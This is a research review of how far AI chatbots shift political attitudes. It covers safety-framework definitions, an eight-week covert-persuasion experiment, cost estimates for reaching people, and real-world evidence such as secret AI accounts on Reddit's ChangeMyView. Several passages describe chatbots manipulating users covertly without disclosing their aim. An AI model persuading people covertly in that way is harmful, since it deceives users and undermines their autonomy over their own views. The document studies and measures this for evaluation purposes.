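In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new warning level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviours systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. The experiments with Gemini 3 Pro recorded changes in both beliefs and behaviours. But the definition doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as "substantial", or what to conclude when beliefs change and behaviour doesn't.

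In April 2024, Anthropic published a persuasion test that compared people's agreement with a claim before and after they read an argument for it, so it measured attitudes but not actions.

EU law focuses more on consequences. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has endorsed, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that pre-release tests must also consider the model's tactics, because researchers can observe these in advance but can't ethically cause serious harm to test for it. Their experiments use small stakes as proxies for the harm the law describes.

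Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute led the Levers experiments, which measured attitudes and compared many models under the same conditions. The results are therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding which are too dangerous to release. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

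OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit, because the harm from an influence operation depends on who runs it, how many people it reaches and what else those people hear. A test with a few thousand paid volunteers measures none of these factors, whereas a company can look for coordinated accounts and suspicious requests in real use.

Monitoring for misuse starts only after people have access to the model, and a company can't watch how others use a model they have downloaded. Finding an influence campaign also doesn't show how many people's minds it changed. That would require comparing the opinions of people who saw it with those of similar people who didn't. Monitoring would also miss people whose views shift during ordinary conversations in which nobody is trying to persuade them.

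## Effects in ordinary chatbot use

In most experiments so far, researchers have recruited people to discuss an assigned subject with an AI. Ordinary users choose their own subjects and usually want help with something other than politics. The same attitude scale can produce very different results in the two settings.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their view.

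Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The open conversation's effect was therefore about 11 times as large on the attitude scale and about 21 times as large on the yes-or-no question, although the second ratio is rough because the 1-point effect could have been rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5.

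If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% margin of error on the covert effect would be about ±0.09 standard deviations, or ±0.05 if people's first and last answers correlated at 0.8. The true effect could therefore be zero or around three times the estimate, but either way it would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

The timing favoured the open conversation, which came at the end, whereas people who met a covert argument in the second week had over a month to forget it. But even if the open conversation's effect of 0.36 had faded over a month as much as GPT-4o's did in the Levers experiments, it would still have been about 0.14, four times the covert effect.

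Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, recommends asking "Compared to what?" of any claim about chatbots. Here the comparison is with an unmodified chatbot, so the 0.034 is the effect of the covert instructions, not of using a chatbot for eight weeks. If ordinary chatbots already lean to one side on economic policy, both groups were exposed to that influence, and the difference between them does not include it.

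### Exposure, style or demand

How much persuasion each person received depended on what they chose to talk about. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of this content was practical, such as requests for information or help with drafting. The collections are not a random sample of users, but they suggest that a particular economic policy would seldom come up.

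Zu cites OpenAI's July 2025 figures of about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users and 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 messages per user. If each conversation contains five messages from the user, that makes roughly 40 conversations over eight weeks. If 3.9% of conversations involve politics of any kind, fewer than two of those 40 would. Kalla's participants may have used their chatbot more than this estimate assumes.

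Low exposure could explain the whole gap. If encountering a covert argument moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, an average shift of 0.034 across the group would mean that about 9% of them had encountered one.

The style of argument may also have mattered. A remark slipped into an answer about household budgets has little room for evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, counted about 26 claims in its standard conversations. A version without facts reduced belief by about 7 points less. But telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did removing the AI's aim of persuading them.

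In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive. Neither experiment suggests that openness helps a chatbot persuade, so secrecy probably doesn't explain why Kalla's covert chatbot was weakly persuasive. The small amount of argument is a more likely explanation. Exposure and style overlap here, since both determine how many facts a person reads.

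The purpose of the open conversation was obvious, so a demand effect could have inflated its result. But to explain the gap by itself, a demand effect would have to account for about 0.33 of the 0.36, which is hard to reconcile with how long such effects last. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot's effect on support for benefits for undocumented students was 0.36 points on a five-point scale right after the conversation and 0.21 points five weeks later. Some of that persistence may come from people repeating their earlier answers to seem consistent.

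Researchers could separate exposure from style by comparing the people in the covert and unmodified groups who raised the policy themselves. The comparison is fair as long as researchers count only the first time someone raises the policy, before the covert chatbot has had a chance to argue. A large effect among these people would suggest that exposure is the explanation, and a small effect would suggest that style is.

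### Exposure and persuasiveness

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people a message reaches varies much more than the share of them it persuades. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, a chatbot that persuades 12% of 10,000 people changes 1,200 minds, while one that persuades 4% of a million changes 40,000.

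In survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates. The researchers then tried to get people to talk with a chatbot, and estimated the cost of each lasting change of opinion, assuming that 5 in every 100 conversations would produce one.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded | Estimated number it could persuade |
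|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 | – |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, if half of American adults saw it |
| Paid survey site (Prolific) | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, if every American member took part |
| YouTube campaign advertisement, no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

The chatbot looks cheaper because the table sharply reduces the advertisement's effect to reflect real-world conditions but leaves the chatbot's effect unchanged. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the table uses the lowest answer, 1%. At 14%, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, the cheapest conversations would cost about $340 per person persuaded. Chen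 and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people on Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people who came from Meta.

A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is also someone who gave a different answer about policy. Nobody measured votes.

Newer models are more persuasive, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that they outperformed campaign advertisements in survey experiments. Doubling a chatbot's effect would halve the cost per person, but it wouldn't get more people to start a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

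People may also object to the outreach itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments force exposure on participants, so they can't show whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

### Chatbots that already have an audience

Campaigns have to pay to reach people, but this matters much less when people come to the chatbot themselves. Someone who asks an assistant whether to support a higher minimum wage has already chosen to consult it and will probably read the whole answer. An experiment that assigns participants a conversation may therefore be a fairly good guide to how the answer affects that person.

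Such questions may also cluster around events. Zu found that when the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election, political use of chatbots in the US did not become much more common, but users expressed more opinions and more extreme ones. A referendum might lead many people to ask about one policy within a few weeks, which would make the dose larger than in an ordinary two-month period.

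The true effect of covert persuasion could be zero. If it does move opinion by 1 percentage point, that would be a million people among 100 million users, compared with the 57,000 that Chen and colleagues estimated for their Meta campaign. But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each person held. A company promoting one side would have only its opponents to convert, so the figure would be about 500,000 if users were evenly split.

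Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional attachments). Kalla's result is some evidence that eight weeks of familiarity alone does not have a large effect. But someone who uses a research chatbot for eight weeks may not be attached to it, so the experiment doesn't rule out stronger influence by companion chatbots, which some people talk to for months or years.

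Whoever controls a widely used assistant could also expose users to more persuasion than Kalla's covert chatbot did. That chatbot waited for the topic to arise, but an owner could have the assistant raise it, choose which facts appear in every answer, or suggest wording when people draft letters. In the writing-assistant experiments, suggestions of that kind changed people's attitudes even when they accepted none of them. An owner who wanted to keep the persuasion secret would have to limit this exposure, because raising a topic too often would make the persuasion easier to notice.

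Research on social media gives some reason to take control of a platform more seriously than individual messages. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, describes an experiment that removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no detectable effects on knowledge, polarisation or behaviour. In another experiment, X's "For You" algorithm shifted users' political attitudes towards conservatism. Feeds differ from chatbots, but both control what users see without needing to attract their attention each time.

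### The debate over real-world evidence

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive effects of AI seen in experiments have not carried over to politics. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

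These results are stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. At $100 per person persuaded, $187 million would buy about 1.9 million people, or under 2% of an electorate of 100 million. A polling error of four points could easily hide that. The polls would also already reflect any change of mind that happened before people answered them. An advertisement made with AI is not a conversation, so its failure is weak evidence about the chatbot experiments.

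Tadepalli's evidence on text messages is more relevant. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that in one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to a chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, out of every million voters targeted, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay that long. The campaign could therefore be ineffective even if the chatbot was very persuasive, because so few voters talked to it.

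Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it describes scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. This is evidence that those operations failed to find an audience, but the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it can't show how well others did.

In one field experiment, people did acknowledge that AI-written comments had changed their views. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum described earlier, for about four months. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Posters give a delta to a reply that changed or significantly challenged their view.

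A delta resembles an answer to a question about whether someone's opinion changed, so it may overstate or understate the change. People also join ChangeMyView to have their opinions challenged, which solves the exposure problem as few other places do. The result contradicts the claim that AI persuasion never happens outside the laboratory, but it is compatible with Simon's argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

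Random assignment during real use would provide better evidence. A company could give a random group of consenting users an assistant with a different political slant, then survey all the consenting users through an apparently unrelated poll. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point on an evenly split question, the study would need about 39,000 people per group, or fewer if researchers also surveyed them beforehand. That sample would be large for an academic study but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

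Researchers outside the company have fewer options. They could ask an assistant the same political questions every week and look for a sudden change in its answers. Such a change might reveal an attempt at persuasion, but not its effect. If an update reached some regions before others, they could compare opinion in those regions, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Reading conversations would not be enough to measure the effect. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), which tested chatbots with people who post toxic comments, reports that its qualitative and quantitative results diverged.

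### Using laboratory effects in a capability evaluation

A laboratory experiment can measure how a model changes the opinions of people who engage with it, but not how many people it would influence in ordinary use, because the researchers set the participants' exposure. To estimate the harm from releasing a model, a developer also has to estimate how many people would talk with it, about what, and for how long.

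Those estimates will differ between uses of the same model, so a single persuasion score can't cover them all. A model used as a campaign's texting service might reach 2% of the people it contacts, while the same model used as a default assistant might reach nearly everyone who uses the product but discuss a given policy with very few of them. The laboratory effect is also not a strict upper limit on the effect per person, since a companion chatbot might influence someone more over a year than an unfamiliar one could in ten minutes.

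Developers could test part of the missing step by recruiting people who agree to receive occasional messages, randomly assigning a model to write to each of them, and counting how many reply and keep talking. A model that raised the reply rate from 1.7% to 3.4% could persuade twice as many people without scoring higher on an attitude scale.
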